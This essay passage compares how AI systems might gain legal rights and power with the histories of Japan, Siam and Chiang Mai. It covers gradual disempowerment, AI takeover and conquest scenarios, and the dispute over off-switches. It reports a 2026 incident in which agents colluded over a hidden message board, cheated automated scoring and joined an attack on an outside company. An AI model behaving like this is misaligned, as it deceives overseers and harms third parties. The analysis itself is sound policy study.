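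*Against Coercion* (2026) comes closer to Hanson. It proposes legal personhood for AI systems, including ownership of the computing power they need and of their own weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). It argues that AIs would benefit from such a contract because it would protect them from each other as well as from humans. If so, AIs might want to keep courts running for their own purposes.

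The history of the three states suggests that Hanson needs a stronger condition. If AI systems kept one code of conduct for themselves and another for outsiders, as Suzuki thinks European states did, Hanson's retired people could lose their savings. Humans would need the AI systems to have law and to extend its protection to humans.

Those who gain legal standing do not necessarily make the law fairer to weaker parties. Japan learned the rules of treaties while trying to escape unequal ones, and in 1876 it imposed an unequal treaty on Korea. Similarly, an AI that gained rights in human courts would learn how contracts work, but it might not feel obliged to offer fair ones to people who later became weaker than it.

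Salib and Goldstein answer the objection that law makes no difference without anyone to enforce it by arguing that humans and AIs would not start in a state of anarchy. They say that judges, police officers and company managers already follow the law, and would not spontaneously treat an AI as an owner if it were legally property. This is a good reason to care about the law now, but a weaker reason to expect it to protect people later if AI systems had by then replaced the judges and police.

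### Institutions that stop needing people

Humans could also lose their standing without being attacked, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need people as workers and customers. If AI took over more of these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people. The losses would reinforce each other, since people with less economic power would have less influence over politics and culture, and people with less political influence would find it harder to protect their income.

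*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes the economic part of this case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work.) It argues that if AI replaces labour, factories and data centres will become more important relative to people, and those who already hold power will become harder to remove.

The princes of Chiang Mai had much the same experience when Bangkok took over their government piece by piece. They ended up with salaries and almost nothing to decide, which is roughly the retirement Hanson described.

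Some optimists consider it acceptable for humans to hold a smaller share of power. European aristocrats lost much of their power during the industrial revolution, but many did not become poorer, and most other people gained. If AI made the world much richer, humans could likewise lose power and still live better than they do now. The weak point of the comparison is that the aristocrats lost power to other people, who lived under the same courts and benefited from the rule that governments should not seize property. AI systems might not benefit from that rule.

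*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and several similar ones. It finds that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. In one, people hand society's decisions over to AI systems and never challenge them.

People often notice when they are losing control, and they object. In 1887 and 1889 angry Japanese subjects stopped two treaties that would have put foreign judges in their courts. But the farmers who rebelled near Chiang Mai in 1889 changed very little. The Japanese government could not rule without the officials, lawyers and taxpayers who opposed the treaties, while Bangkok could send troops and officials from elsewhere. If this difference explains the results, people are most likely to stop a loss of control while institutions still depend on them.

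### Playing AI systems off against one another

Siam bargained with France and Britain by using their rivalry and by offering them land and, in 1917, its support in the war.

Humans would start with far more than that, because they own the land, power stations and chip factories and can decide which AI systems get computing time. But they could trade much of this away only once. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources lasts only until the resources have gone to whoever values them most. Siam ceded Kedah to Britain in 1909, so it needed other arguments in 1925.

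Humans might also be useful allies. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes a scenario in which groups of AI systems race each other for resources. A group that waits grows stronger but risks losing everything to a group that strikes first, so a group with human support might strike early. Humans would therefore have some value in a conflict, but they would not necessarily be safe. If the systems needed human help and could not buy it, they might use terror to get it, as Cortés did.

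Siam's wartime allies treated it less harshly, but not generously. They gave it a seat at the peace conference but kept their own courts in Bangkok for years afterward. An ally that is useful in a war loses much of its value when the war ends, so humans would be wise to get their terms in writing beforehand. They would also need someone able to hold the winning AI systems to those terms.

All of this depends on the systems remaining rivals. Wei Dai thinks they could coordinate far more easily than humans, perhaps by merging. Others doubt it. Two systems would need a clear statement of each other's goals to combine them fairly, and nobody knows how to get one from a neural network. A program that can copy itself to another computer may also be able to break a promise and disappear more easily than a person can. And merging would not settle how much weight each side's goals should receive,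 which is the kind of disagreement that starts wars between humans.

There may be few rival AIs. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran up to three leading AIs in a million copies, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Ten independent minds would still be more than the two empires that Siam dealt with. But a position between rivals can disappear quickly, as Korea's had by 1905.

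An incident in July 2026 provides some of the best evidence so far of how AI agents behave towards one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 records from OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately on security tests found a way to exchange messages and helped one another cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company. They divided up the work, and some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others.

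Nobody had told these agents to cooperate, and the message board appeared within days. That counts against any plan that relies on owners to keep AI agents apart. It is much weaker evidence that rival systems would cooperate. Most of the activity came from a single OpenAI model, so the agents were largely copies of one system, and one agent lost nothing when another passed its test. Similarly, Siam could not have learned how France would treat Britain from the cooperation between French officials in Bangkok and Saigon.

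One agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, according to a reader who quoted its reasoning in the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, although they worked hard to fool the automatic scoring. The investigators could study only what OpenAI had agreed to, which was mostly one week of activity.

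A better test would give systems from competing developers something scarce to divide and include a human party that one of them could gain by supporting. Without results from such tests, there is little direct evidence for either Wei Dai's prediction that AI systems would merge easily or the hope that they would remain rivals.

Humans may be easier to divide than AI systems. In Kokotajlo's cases, the newcomers divided local factions by offering them help against their enemies. Companies and governments compete over AI today, and a capable system could offer one of them an advantage over the others. The most-favoured-nation clause kept the European powers from being divided this way in Japan for decades, but human governments have no similar agreement about what they would accept from an AI.

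### The rules that humans write now

Humans are currently in the position of the nineteenth-century powers, deciding whether to admit AI systems and on what terms. Like the European jurists, they have not agreed on a standard. *Against Coercion* leaves open which systems should qualify and how to count them when one system can be copied a thousand times overnight.

Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities without human oversight, or keep their activities private, and they are undecided about letting AIs vote. An AI with property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules. Salib and Goldstein regard this deterrent as one of the main benefits of giving AIs rights, because an AI that expects to be deleted anyway has no reason to fear a lesser penalty.

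The most disputed reserved power is the power to shut an AI down. Some experts fear that legal rights for AI would make it unlawful to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time, and that courts resolve this by weighing one right against another under due process. An AI could therefore have rights that a court could override in an emergency.

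If AI systems came to care about equality, they might object even to an off-switch that nobody used, as the Siamese government objected to the consuls' unused power to remove cases. Wei Dai also points out that an AI that humans can shut down could not easily merge with one that they cannot, so the off-switch might put the AI at a disadvantage, and its owners would be under pressure to remove the switch.

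There is also disagreement over when to grant rights, and the historical cases support different answers. Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs private-law rights too early rather than too late, because an early grant would make humans' promise to cooperate more believable. They think humans could still withdraw the rights if an AI did something terrible. Britain took a smaller risk of this kind with Japan in 1894, but it kept its courts there until the codes were complete. The Ottomans first gave foreigners the right to own land, then waited decades for the consular courts to close.
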